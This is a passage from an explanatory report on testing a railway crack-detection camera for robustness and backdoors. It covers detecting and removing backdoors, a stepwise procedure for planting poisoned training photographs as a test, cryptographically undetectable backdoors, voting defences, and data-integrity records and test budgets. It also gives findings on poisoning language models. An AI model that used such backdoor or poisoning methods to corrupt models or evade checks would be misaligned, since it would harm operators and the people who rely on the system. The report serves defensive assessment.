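Evaluators later ran the four top-scoring programs on language models whose triggers worked less reliably. The worst result was about as bad as guessing, though they had only 12 such models. In an earlier round with question-answering models, weaker triggers typically lowered the AUC by less than 0.05. An attacker who can try many times may be content with a trigger that works one time in three, so a tester should not assume that a dangerous backdoor works reliably.

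Detection programs tuned for one set of models often did poorly on another. Some did well in one round of image classification but failed in the next, which involved the same task. Detection became harder as models grew, especially with weight analysis. Combining programs from several teams worked better than combining programs from a single team.

Clean models caused false alarms because they had learned shortcuts of their own, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans" and warn that attackers can exploit them too. If the assessor finds a small mark that hides most cracks, nobody may know whether someone planted the weakness or the model picked it up by accident. The camera should fail the assessment in either case, because a contractor could exploit the mark.

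If backdoors are rare, most of the alarms a buyer sees may be false. Suppose a screening program catches 90% of poisoned models, wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, and examines 1,000 models, of which 10 are poisoned. It flags nine poisoned models and 99 clean ones, so only one alarm in 12 is real. One of the 892 models it passes is poisoned. An alarm therefore justifies an investigation but doesn't prove fraud.

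Weight analysis needs many comparable models, which an operator buying one camera doesn't have. The assessor could instead train a second model on the 160,000 photographs that did not come from the subcontractor, then find the smallest mark on the rail that makes each model miss most cracks. If that mark covers 8% of the rail for the second model but only 0.5% for the delivered model, the assessor should examine the subcontractor's photographs for anything resembling the smaller mark.

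Removing a known backdoor is unreliable. In one snapshot of TrojAI's ranking for repaired language models, the triggers still worked 66% of the time after the highest-ranked repair. Another team reduced this to 40.5%, but its models then scored about 25% on a four-choice knowledge test, the same as guessing. A supplier with a poisoned model should train a new one without the suspect data.

### Retraining with known poison

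Neither kind of inspection measures how well the supplier would cope with a future attack. An assessor can find out by poisoning the training data on purpose, much as Souly and colleagues did:

1. Choose a test mark that appears in none of the real photographs, such as a small blue triangle. Add it to photographs of cracked rail and label them "sound".
2. Mix 50, 100, 250 or 500 of these into copies of the subcontractor's deliveries, without telling the people who screen them.
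3. Have the supplier screen the data and train a model as usual.
4. Add the blue triangle to the held-back photographs of defects and count how many the model misses. Do the same with a model trained without the poison, because the triangle may hide some cracks by itself.
5. Repeat the test with other marks and with new random starting values for the parameters.

If 100 planted photographs have no effect and 250 make the system miss nearly every crack, the operator knows roughly how much poisoned data the supplier's screening has to catch. The operator should record both the number of planted photographs and their percentage of the training set, because the percentage alone could be misleading if the next training set is larger.

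The screening has a separate result. If the screeners find all 59 planted photographs, the operator can be 95% confident that they would find at least 95% of photographs poisoned in the same way. They might still miss every clean-label poisoned photograph, so the assessor should plant some of those too.

The assessor should also scatter the poisoned photographs through the training data as a real attacker would, because when Souly and colleagues packed more poisoned examples into each batch, the attack needed more of them to succeed. The assessor should test the model after all its training is complete. To save money, the supplier can continue training from a partly trained model, as the researchers did in some of their experiments.

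This test measures the supplier's process and does not check whether the delivered camera already has a backdoor. The supplier must also delete the deliberately poisoned models so that nobody installs one by mistake.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) argue in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable in principle. They consider a customer who pays an outside company to train a model. The company wants to be able to change the model's answer to any input later by using a secret key to alter that input slightly.

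Their first theorem concerns testers who can only submit inputs and see the answers. It relies on digital signatures, which are codes that are easy to check but practically impossible to forge without the key. The company adds a signature checker to the model and treats part of each input as a possible signature. The model gives the wrong answer when the signature is valid and otherwise behaves exactly like the model without the checker. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find any difference. The theorem applies to every training method, provided that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography also assumes they exist.

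A tester who could read the model's parameters might notice the signature checker. The second theorem covers this case, but only for certain simple networks with one hidden layer, whose parameters the training program draws at random and never adjusts. The company draws them from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret direction. Adding the key to an input reverses the sign of every value in the hidden layer, which reverses the answer. No efficient program, even one given the parameters and the training data, can tell this model from one without the backdoor unless it can solve lattice problems, which also underlie post-quantum encryption.

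The company in the second theorem uses the correct training data and training program and tampers only with the random numbers, so screening the data would find nothing. The researchers also prove that a dishonest trainer can build a network that further training does not change at all, so a buyer cannot count on a little extra training to remove a backdoor.

The second theorem does not cover the deep networks that cameras normally use, although *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends undetectability to a large class of deep networks. The attacker also needs precise control of the input. Paint on a rail, photographed from a moving train, is very unlikely to reproduce an exact signature, though Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes would make the method less fragile. A language model that reads repair reports is more exposed to this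 attack because the contractor chooses every character in them.

Later work has narrowed the threat. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned data. For the backdoor to work on new inputs, the model must learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs during training. A defender with the same number of examples, correctly sorted into triggers and other inputs, could run the same training and learn the same rule. The attacker therefore cannot plant a backdoor whose rule is too hard for such a defender to learn.

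Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule was easy to learn, the attacker's models recognised triggers with 86 to 94% accuracy and the defender's with 85 to 93%. When it was hard to learn, both were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The defender needs examples of triggers, though, and having the model's parameters doesn't automatically provide them. When the trigger was a combination of phrases, an existing inversion method produced good enough examples for combinations of up to eight phrases, but most attempts failed with ten.

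This result covers an employee of the subcontractor who adds pictures of cracked rail with a yellow mark and labels them "sound". It does not cover an employee who uses a secret key to design the altered pictures, or a supplier who writes the training program. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, try to remove backdoors without finding them. Suppose that a program for adding numbers gives wrong answers to some sums. To work out 37 + 45, a user can pick a random number, such as 12, ask the program for 37 + 12 and 45 − 12, and then ask it to add the two answers. By repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result, the user avoids most of the errors.

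The researchers prove that similar methods work for models when the correct answers follow fairly simple formulas, for example ones close to a linear function or a polynomial. Whether a photograph shows a cracked rail is unlikely to follow such a formula. They also warn that randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, is a poor defence here because a malicious trainer can make the model give the wrong answer for the noisy copies as well.

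### Voting among models trained on separate data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) offers a guarantee that holds whatever the trigger looks like. It divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote. Adding or removing a photograph affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

Suppose that 100 models vote on a photograph and 70 say "defect" while 30 say "sound". An attacker who adds 20 poisoned photographs can change at most 20 votes, which would make the result 50 to 50. If the operator counts a tie as "defect", the answer cannot change. In general, the vote withstands

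(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) ÷ 2

added or removed photographs, rounded down, as long as ties go to the winner.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) describes how the method assigns each photograph to a part by a calculation on the picture and its label. Changing either may move the photograph to another part and so affect two models, the one trained on the old part and the one trained on the new. In the example, the guarantee would then cover only ten altered photographs.

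*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee covers backdoors if the attack depends on poisoned training data. The models give the same answer to a marked photograph as they would have given without the poison. That answer is still wrong if the yellow mark would have caused an error in models trained on clean data.

Splitting the data this way reduces accuracy, because each model learns from only a small part of it. With 100 models, each would have only 2,000 of the supplier's 200,000 photographs. On a standard set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers for at least half the test pictures against more than 500 pictures added to the training data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures used to compare defences against adversarial inputs, they could do so against only nine. To withstand 250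 added photographs, the supplier would need at least 500 models that all agreed, each trained on about 400 photographs.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees by using each photograph to train several models, assigned in a planned pattern. But large improvements may be impossible. If the unproved conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* is correct, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the individual models learn well from little data.

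The method could protect better against poisoning if the supplier divided the data by source. If the supplier used the subcontractor's 40,000 photographs for 20 of the 100 models and its own for the other 80, the employee could influence only 20 votes. Whenever at least 51 of the other 80 models agreed, the employee could not change the result even by poisoning all 40,000 photographs. The camera might then miss its accuracy target on clean photographs, so the operator should ask for this division only after seeing how accurate the vote is.

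### A contract clause for poisoning

The operator's clause on fog and paint does not cover poisoning, which is treated separately. The draft European standard prEN 18282 has a part on testing resistance to poisoning, but the operator needs terms it can use now. The figures below are examples.

1. The supplier shall give the assessor the training photographs with their labels and sources, the training program and the finished model.
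2. The assessor shall supply the random numbers for the final training run and watch the supplier carry it out.
3. The assessor shall spend 200 hours on one graphics processor and 10 working days searching for a single mark, covering at most 1% of the visible rail surface, that hides defects. The system fails if any such mark hides more than 10% of the defects it otherwise finds, whatever the origin of the weakness.
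4. The assessor shall plant 250 poisoned photographs among copies of the subcontractor's deliveries in each of three trial training runs, with a different mark each time. After the usual screening and training, no mark may hide more than 2% of the defects that the resulting model finds without it.

If a camera passes, the assessor could not find a mark of that size within the budget, and the supplier's process withstood three known attacks. Neither result rules out a backdoor with a larger or subtler trigger, or one that was already in a public model the supplier built on. The second paragraph of the clause stops the supplier from choosing the random numbers, but the assessor would still have to notice any malicious code in the training program.

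Even if the operator cannot find a backdoor, it can limit the damage by sending inspectors to a random 5% of the repairs that the camera marks as "sound". A contractor who used a secret trigger to hide 60 bad repairs would have about a 95% chance of being caught at least once, and the inspectors would not need to know the trigger.

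## Data records and integrity controls that the tests depend on

A test shows how a system behaves on the data in the test. If the rail camera marks 2,850 of the operator's 3,000 photographs as "defect", anyone can verify the count by running the test again. But only records can support claims about whether the supplier trained the model on pictures of the same cracks, whether the model file on the train is the one the assessor tested, or who labelled a particular training photograph "sound".

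Good records don't show that a system works. A supplier could document the origin of all 200,000 training photographs and still deliver a camera that misses half the cracks in fog. The operator needs both records and tests. The supplier has to start keeping records when it collects the first photograph, because it can't reliably reconstruct them later.

*AI Data Security* (2025) gives detailed advice on such records. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and cybersecurity agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is guidance, so a supplier has to follow it only if a contract requires it.

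### Where the data and components came from

Provenance is the recorded origin of data or a model and every change made to it since. For a photograph of rail, the record might give the camera, place, time, supplier, and each later step, such as cropping. If the supplier learns that one labeller took bribes, it can pull out that person's work. Without the record, it would have to suspect all 200,000 photographs.

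A provenance record misses anything that happened before it began, and it can contain false entries. For example, if a subcontractor buys photographs from an unknown company and enters them as its own, the record will look complete but be false. NSA recommends a signed ledger in which people can add entries but cannot alter old ones. This prevents secret changes to existing entries, but it does not prevent people from adding false ones.

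The guidance also recommends content credentials, which are signed details of a picture's origin and edits, attached to the picture. If the camera signed each photograph when it was taken, adding a yellow mark later on a computer would break the signature, but painting the mark on the rail beforehand would not. According to the guidance, credentials alone can't establish whether a picture is "true".

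A component inventory, often called an AI bill of materials, lists what went into the product, including the public model the supplier started from, the datasets, the software libraries and the version of each. If researchers later find a backdoor in a public model, the operator can quickly check whether its camera depends on that model. An inventory doesn't reveal undiscovered flaws or components the supplier left out. It may also name a public model without naming the data used to train it.

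NSA wants developers of public models to give assurances about their data and sources, and urges caution with models that lack these assurances. Buyers should also consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from "known compromised data". An honest developer could still sign such a certificate for a model with an undiscovered backdoor, because the certificate covers only known compromises.

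### Whether anyone changed the data

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single pixel changes the code completely, and modern hashes have no known practical method for making a second file with the same code. The operator can store the hashes of its 3,000 held-back photographs and recalculate them before each test to see whether anyone has swapped a photograph. It should keep the stored hashes somewhere else, because this check would not detect an intruder who replaced both a photograph and its hash.

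A hash can show that a file changed after hashing, but it can't show that the file was sound before. Suppose the subcontractor's employee adds yellow marks on Monday and the supplier hashes the delivery on Tuesday. Every later check will confirm that the marked files are intact. Hashing each photograph in the camera would expose the marks, but the employee could still poison the data by changing labels without altering the photographs, so the supplier has to hash the labels too.

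Hashes are especially useful for datasets that consist of web addresses, because attackers can poison these datasets by buying expired domains. NSA estimates that buying enough domains often costs about $1,000 and sometimes as little as $60. If the publisher hashes each picture when listing it, anyone who downloads the dataset can discard pictures that have changed. This doesn't work for general web crawls, because nobody has selected an original version to compare with. The guidance suggests trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, and advises organisations not to use crawled data they cannot check properly.

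A digital signature links a hash to the holder of a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The agencies recommend that someone sign the original data and that anyone who revises it sign the revision. The supplier would then know who had approved a poisoned batch, but a valid signature would not keep the batch out of the training data, and anyone who steals a key can sign as its owner. The agencies also recommend signatures that resist quantum computers, which is sensible for a railway that may need to trust its records for decades.

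Version control keeps every version of the data, labels and training program, and links each model to the versions that produced it. If an update makes the camera worse, engineers can see what changed. Version control doesn't show whether a change was a good idea, and it misses work that somebody does on a laptop outside the system. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires attack tests for military systems, and requires test plans to use data and model versions to identify changes over time. It notes that training can produce different models from the same data, so a supplier that wants to recreate a model must also record the random numbers used in training.

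Resized and cropped copies need their own records because their hashes differ from the original's. NSA advises storing each lasting change as a new entry with a description of what changed. The supplier should also check the database's certificate before every training run. If the check fails, the supplier should abort the run and audit the whole database.

Access logs record who opened or changed a file and when. They can show, for example, that the supplier's engineer opened the held-back test set, or that one account changed 300 labels at three in the morning. They are much less useful for catching people who misuse access they are supposed to have, such as a bribed labeller, whose log may look normal because labellers change labels every day.

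### Labelling records and data cards

Labelling records are better at exposing a dishonest labeller. They show who chose each label, when, under which instructions, and whether anyone disagreed. Suppose 20 people each labelled 2,000 of the subcontractor's photographs, and one of them was paid to label 200 photographs of cracked rails "sound". A second inspector relabels 100 photographs from each person without seeing the first labels. The inspector disagrees with about two of the 100 labels from most people but with 12 from one person, which is far too many to be chance. That person might have been badly trained or given harder photographs, so someone still has to look at the disputed ones.

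Labelling records don't expose mistakes that every labeller makes. If no inspector can see a certain kind of faint crack, the inspectors will all agree that a rail with that crack is sound.

A data card documents how a dataset was created. According to the US Department of Defense, it can cover the data's sources, how the data were collected and labelled, their intended use, and decisions that affect the model's performance. A model card reports how a model performed under various conditions and what uses its developers intended. Military test strategies must include both cards.

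The cards are quick to read and can reveal gaps that would be hard to spot in thousands of separate records. If the rail camera's data card shows that the supplier took every photograph between May and September, the model has probably never been trained on images of snow. However, the supplier writes the card and can leave out awkward facts, so the operator should check some of it against the underlying records, for example by counting the photographs from each month. Those records may also have gaps or false entries, and NSA warns of both missing details and details that an attacker has altered.

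### How provenance helps an inspector find poison

Provenance records also make inspections more effective. Suppose someone has hidden 200 poisoned photographs in the subcontractor's 40,000, an inspector would recognise any of them on sight, and the operator can afford 1,000 checks. If the inspector draws at random from all 200,000 training photographs, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being poisoned. The probability of missing every poisoned photograph is about

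0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

If the inspector draws only from the subcontractor's photographs, each has a 1 in 200 chance of being poisoned, and the probability falls to about

0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%.

An exact calculation, which accounts for the inspector never drawing the same photograph twice, gives 0.6%. Without knowing each photograph's source, the inspector would have to check about 5,000 photographs to do as well.

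The calculation depends on correct records. If half of the poisoned photographs were wrongly listed as the supplier's own, the chance of finding nothing among the subcontractor's would rise to about 8%. The chance would also be about 8% if the records were correct but the inspector recognised only half of the poisoned photographs in the sample. Extra checks may not help at all against clean-label poison. The operator should also sample some of the supplier's own 160,000 photographs, in case it suspects the wrong company.

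If the inspector checks 1,000 of the 40,000 photographs and finds no poison, the operator can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 120 poisoned photographs remain. The language models that Souly and colleagues tested withstood 100 poisoned documents but not 250, and the operator shouldn't assume that a camera would be any more robust. If the inspector finds poison, the supplier has to check or discard the entire delivery, because a sample of 1,000 would typically contain only five of the 200 poisoned photographs.

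NSA also suggests adding clean data to dilute a small amount of poison. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, published later in 2025, extra clean data made little difference, which casts doubt on this advice. Discarding data from a suspect source is safer than diluting it, but the supplier can discard it only if it knows which data came from that source.

### Four datasets and a trusted agent

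The US Department of Defense divides the data for a military system into four datasets:

| Dataset | Purpose | Shared with the developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | To fit the model, never to evaluate its operational performance | Yes |
| Validation | To check how well the model is learning and adjust the training settings | Yes |
| Test | To assess the trained model's abilities and limits | Yes, so that developers and testers evaluate it consistently |
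| Independent test | To assess operational performance on unseen data | No |

The operator's 3,000 held-back photographs are an independent test dataset in this scheme. A contract that used the manual's terms but reserved only "the test dataset" for the assessor could therefore protect the wrong photographs. The manual itself omits "independent" in a later paragraph, which instructs test organisations to withhold "the test datasets".

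The independent dataset must represent operational conditions and allow for erroneous inputs. It should include the kinds of data the model learned from and new kinds that show how well it handles change. It may contain synthetic data if the test plan identifies them. It should also grow over time, as defined beforehand in the requirements and test plans. The railway could add each newly discovered type of defect but report results on the original 3,000 separately, so that scores from different years remain comparable.

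A "trusted agent" helps build and maintain the test datasets. The programme manager and the test organisations jointly appoint the agent, who then works with the test organisations to choose and withhold data that the developers did not use for training. The manual doesn't define who qualifies. A programme manager under pressure to deliver on time might prefer an agreeable agent, so a buyer who copies this arrangement should require the agent to be independent of both the supplier and the buyer's own project team.

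For the railway, a university laboratory could fill the role. It would store the photographs, log everyone who opened them, run the supplier's system on its own computers and return only the counts. Before the test, it could give the supplier a single hash of the complete set. The hash would reveal nothing useful about the photographs, but would later prove that nobody had replaced easy ones with harder ones after seeing the results.

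### How test data leak into training

Leakage occurs when a model or its developers get information during training that they should not have, which makes the test score too high. It can happen even if the test files are kept secret. Suppose the operator gave the supplier some footage for training, and 600 of the operator's 3,000 held-back photographs show the same defects as that footage from slightly different positions. The system finds the defects in all 600 and in 94% of the other 2,400. Its total is 2,856, or 95.2%, which passes the clean test, although the system would miss the 95% target on new defects.

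The manual requires that the independent dataset have "no common instance" with the other three. Two neighbouring frames of the same crack could satisfy that rule, because they are different photographs. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), which draws on audits by the Austrian certification company TÜV Austria, describes a medical case with the same problem. The developers of a model for detecting pneumonia divided 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients at random. X-rays of the same patient ended up in both the training and the validation data, so the model could recognise patients instead of the disease. When the developers later kept each patient's X-rays in the same dataset, the model did worse.

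Exact copies are easy to find because they have the same hash, but near-duplicates don't, so NSA also recommends fuzzy matching, which looks for similar files, and clustering, which groups them. For the rail camera, the place and date of each photograph would be more reliable than either method. The trusted agent could compare them with the supplier's training records and remove any held-back photograph taken within, say, 50 metres of a training photograph. The margin must be larger than any error in the train's recorded position.

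Schweighofer and colleagues describe several other kinds of leakage:

- The data can contain the answer in disguise. If a system predicts rail breaks from maintenance records, a repair order number that staff enter only after confirming a break gives the answer away.
- File formats can do the same. If the supplier saved every photograph of a defect in one format and every photograph of sound rail in another, the model might learn to recognise the format.
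- With data collected over time, a random division lets a model learn from the future. A system that predicts breaks in March should not have learned from April's repairs.
- Preparing all the data together can leak information too, for example if the supplier adjusts the brightness of its training photographs using an average that includes the test photographs.

One way to find leaks in tabular data is to train a simple model on each column separately. A column that predicts the answer almost perfectly is suspect. Other leaks are hard to detect, so Schweighofer and colleagues do not want developers to inspect test data "in any way". For example, a supplier that knows the test contains many cracks near welds can improve the camera's score by concentrating on welds, even if it never trains on a test photograph.

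### What European law and standards require of data

According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage their training, validation and test data. Their data management must cover, among other things, where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, what they are supposed to represent, and which gaps matter. For the system's purpose, the data must be relevant, representative enough, and as complete and error-free as possible. They must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system. For example, photographs from a dry desert railway might not be enough for a line with wet leaves on the rails.

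The law does not require perfect data. The summary on the European Commission's page omits the qualification and requires data "free of errors", but the page states that such summaries are not legally binding. One of the Act's explanatory passages, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67*, applies the quality criteria to labels as well. The article does not require hashes, signatures or access logs, so a provider could carefully document where its data came from and still be unable to prove that nobody had changed it since.

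The 2026 amendment deleted a paragraph about using sensitive personal data to correct bias but left these criteria unchanged. Like Article 15, they do not apply yet and may never apply directly to the rail camera.

The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality in more detail. ISO/IEC published the first four parts in 2024, and the European standards bodies have since proposed adopting them. Part 1 is an overview. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-2* (2025), the draft European version of part 2, sets out a model of data quality, ways to measure it and guidance on reporting the results. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3* (2024) contains requirements for managing data quality but "does not define a detailed process, methods or metrics". CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2024) covers the process, including how to organise labelling. A supplier that claims to follow "ISO/IEC 5259" should therefore specify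 which part it follows and which measures and limits it chose.

A separate European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI (prEN 18284)*, is meant to support Article 10 by defining metrics and methods for assessing whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct. It was still under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authority.

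*CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025), an outline from June 2025 by the head of the working group, gives some idea of what to expect. It lists separate parts on poisoned data and poisoned labels, both of which refer to the European cybersecurity work. Separating them is useful because an attacker can change a label without changing the image. The outline also includes "semantic independence of testing data", which probably means that test data must differ in content from the training data. If so, neighbouring frames of the same crack could not be split between training and testing.

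### No clean measure of completeness

A standard can require metrics for the completeness and representativeness of data, but good ones may not exist. EASA's *Concept Paper*, guidance on machine learning in aviation, lists both properties among the main challenges. To find ways to measure them, the MLEAP project team working for EASA reviewed more than 80 sources and identified over 15 factors that influence them. The team tried the most promising methods on small practice datasets, then larger ones, and finally data from the project's aviation systems.

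Some methods gave useful results for tables and images, but not for speech. Most of the tools were designed for other purposes, and none could isolate even some of the factors. The team concluded that all the methods "remain fuzzy" and need careful expert analysis, but it found them helpful for organising an assessment and dismissed only a few. If a supplier reports that its data are "93% representative", the operator should ask what the figure measures and what would make it fall.

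Schweighofer and colleagues point out that nobody has defined exactly what "representative" means for complex data under the AI Act. They propose describing the conditions of use precisely and then drawing test data from them at random. Their example shows why the operator should record how it chose its photographs. A system gets 85% of red pieces and 20% of blue pieces right. If 20% of the pieces are red, its overall accuracy is 33%, but a test with equal numbers of each gives about 52%. Both figures are correct for their samples, but someone who doesn't know how the tester chose the sample can't tell which one applies in service.

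The operator can count its photographs by line, season, light, weather and type of defect. If only 12 of the 3,000 show defects at night in rain, the test gives little evidence of how the system performs in those conditions. Counting finds gaps only in conditions that someone thought to list. The MLEAP team therefore recommends examining the trained model as well as the operating domain, since a cluster of unexpected errors may reveal a condition that nobody listed.

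### Records for each test

| Test | Records it needs | Problem if they are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | Hashes of the photographs and labels; place and date of all training and test photographs; access log for the held-back set | The model may have learned from the same defects |
| Simulated fog | Version and settings of the fog program; visibility used for each photograph; types of damage used in training | Nobody can repeat the test or tell whether the model trained on the same fog |
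| Real fog or a dirty lens | Place, time, measured visibility and state of the lens; independently checked labels | The photographs may show conditions outside the operating domain |
| Painted patterns | Hash of the model file; inventory entry for the public model behind it; attack settings, number of queries and successful patterns | The assessor may attack the wrong version or overlook attacks that transfer from the public model |
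| Mathematical proof | Hash of the model file; exact arithmetic and image processing; the formula; version of the verifier | The proof may not cover the delivered product |
| Screening for poisoned data | Source, labeller and change history of every training photograph | The inspector cannot concentrate on a suspect source |
| Search for a backdoor in the finished model | Component inventory; hash of the model file; versions of the data, training program and random numbers | Nobody can trace a suspicious trigger to its origin |
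| Training with planted poison | Sealed list of the planted photographs; separate version of the data; proof that the supplier deleted the trial models | Planted photographs or a poisoned model may end up in the product |

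## Budgeting the tests

To test the rail camera, the operator needs photographs, specialists, computers, an inspection train and the supplier's cooperation. Specialists' time costs the most and computing the least, so the operator should estimate working days before looking at prices.

### What the operator pays for

| Category | What it includes | What makes it expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | Collecting, labelling and storing photographs | Rare defects, disputed labels |
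| Staff | Specialists who run the attacks, inspectors who check the altered photographs | Defences that need a new kind of attack |
| Computing | Processors for attacks, simulations and trial training runs | Large models, defences with random parts |
| Access | The supplier's engineers, a secure workspace | Terms left open until after the contract |
| Physical trials | Train, track time, paint, scrap rail | Waiting for fog |
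| Independent assessment | Test plan, check of records, verdict | High day rates |
| Retest reserve | New photographs, repeated tests | Failures discovered late |

Planners easily forget to keep a reserve for fixes and retesting. In Instruction 5000.98, the Department of Defense tells its planners to consider the time and resources needed to correct faults and then verify the corrections.

Test data can cost more than everything else in the test budget. Suppose that one photograph in a thousand shows a defect and an inspector spends five seconds on each photograph. Finding one defect then takes 83 minutes on average, and finding 3,000 takes about 520 working days. Starting from maintenance records is much faster because they list defects that someone has already found, but the test set will then lack the kinds that inspectors overlook.

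Buyers can get access for testing most cheaply before they sign the contract, while bidders are still competing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* notes that developers decide who may examine their models and in what form. The US Department of Defense's manual for military purchases, *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024), requires every request for proposals to include an early outline of the tests and their resources. It also requires contracts to give testers access to the supplier's facilities, test data and development networks. If a railway set the same requirements, bids would include the cost of access.

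### Computing time

The time for a test on one processor is

hours = photographs × evaluations per photograph ÷ evaluations per second ÷ 3,600,

and the cost is the hours multiplied by the hourly price. An evaluation is one run of the model on one picture. For a gradient attack, the number per photograph is the number of steps multiplied by the number of restarts. The speeds below are assumptions: 500 evaluations a second when the program also computes a gradient, and 2,000 when it needs only the answer.

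| Test | Evaluations | Assumed speed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 photographs, clean and in simulated fog | 12,000 | 2,000 a second | 6 seconds |
| Gradient attack on 3,000 photographs, 100 steps, 5 restarts | 1.5 million | 500 a second | 50 minutes |
| The same attack with 8 positions for the paint and 30 simulated conditions | 360 million | 500 a second | 200 hours |
| Randomised smoothing, 100,000 samples for each of 3,000 photographs | 300 million | 2,000 a second | 42 hours |
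| One training run, 200,000 photographs, 100 passes | 20 million | 500 a second | 11 hours |

Testing the realistic painted patterns takes all 200 hours in the operator's clause. The assessor should measure the actual speeds on the first day, because they can vary greatly with the level of access. If the supplier provided only the finished product, running at ten photographs a second, even the 50-minute attack would take 42 hours and could no longer use gradients.

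Some defences also make attacks much slower. Tramèr and colleagues defeated one such defence by averaging the gradient over 20,000 copies of each picture. With 100 steps and no restarts, this attack would take about 139 days on one processor for 3,000 photographs. The assessor could try 100 photographs first, which takes 111 hours, and hire more processors only if the attack works.

Processor time is nevertheless cheap. *AgenticRed* (2026), a paper on automated attacks against language models, reports a five-day search that used 360 processor-hours and cost about $500 to $1,000, or $1.40 to $2.80 per processor-hour. At those prices, 200 processor-hours would cost $280 to $560. The railway should pay roughly the same hourly price, since anyone can rent such processors. But the length of the search doesn't indicate how many hours the railway will need, because attacking a language model is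 a different task. The reported cost also excludes the researchers' time.

### Published prices

The British certification company BSI intends to charge €4,356 a day, for a minimum of three days, to examine technical documents, datasets and models under the AI Act, according to its *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025). With the application fee of €6,535, a new client would pay at least €19,603 for this part. BSI charges another €2,390 a day to assess the supplier's quality management system, and at least €2,720 a year afterwards. Small and medium-sized firms get discounts of 10 to 20%.

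The railway can use these fees mainly as a day rate for expert assessors. They would not cover 20 days of attacks with painted patterns, and the rail camera may never need this kind of assessment. BSI published the fees in October 2025, while it was still seeking designation as an assessment body under the Act.

Estimates of certification costs also depend on what they include. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) describes a dispute over such estimates when the AI Act was still a proposal. Ben Mueller, a think-tank analyst, included the cost of setting up a quality management system, which runs to hundreds of thousands of euros. European Commission staff called that misleading because most companies making AI systems already had one. The operator should likewise ask which of a supplier's costs arise only from this purchase.

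EASA (2024) gives a budget of €1.475 million for MLEAP, a two-year research project on certification. One of the project's three aviation systems, which finds aircraft damage in photographs, closely resembles the rail camera. A third of the budget is about €490,000, but the team spent much of its effort reviewing and comparing methods, so this is not a fair price for testing one product. The slides describe data quality as "complex and costly" but give no figure for it. A railway can better estimate the cost of data by timing its staff as they photograph and label 50 defects.

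Estimates in person-days transfer between countries better than prices, because day rates vary. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, and its German counterpart, BSI (not the British company of the same name), certify products such as firewalls within a fixed number of days. Their *Strengthening Cybersecurity with Fixed Time Cybersecurity Certification of IT-Products* (2022) gives a range of 15 to 60 person-days. The operator's clauses allow 20 days for painted patterns and 10 for a backdoor search, and the total of 30 is within that range. But the agencies' evaluators have long experience with ordinary security products, and a team new to learned systems may need longer.

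### Dividing a fixed budget

The American military bases the amount of independent testing on risk. The DoD manual calls this a "risk-based level of test" and lists nine factors that may affect it, including the system's complexity, the quality of the requirements, the adequacy of earlier tests and the sensitivity to failure. If the supplier has already tested the camera well, the operator can reuse some of the data and spend its money elsewhere.

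The manual has no scoring method, but an older document does. DOT&E's *Guidelines for Operational Test and Evaluation of Information and Business Systems* (2010), from the Pentagon's operational test office, rates each risk by its likelihood and its effect on the mission:

| | Minimal effect | Moderate effect | Severe effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Likely** | Level II | Level III | Level III |
| **Possible** | Level I | Level II | Level III |
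| **Negligible likelihood** | Level I | Level I | Level II |

At level I, testers rely mainly on data from other tests. Level II adds an independent test with typical users in realistic conditions, and level III requires a full, dedicated operational test. For each capability, the riskiest item determines the level. Testers who are unsure about a likelihood should rate it high.

The matrix works poorly for the rail camera. A missed crack can derail a train, so fog, a dirty lens, painted patterns and backdoors all have a severe effect, and every one that is at least possible goes to level III. To follow the matrix, the operator would have to test everything thoroughly, which it cannot afford. DOT&E seems to have expected this problem, since it doubts in a footnote that the approach would help beyond information and business systems. In other kinds of systems, more of the risks involve loss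 of life.

A finer method estimates what each test is worth:

expected benefit = *w* × *d* × *h*,

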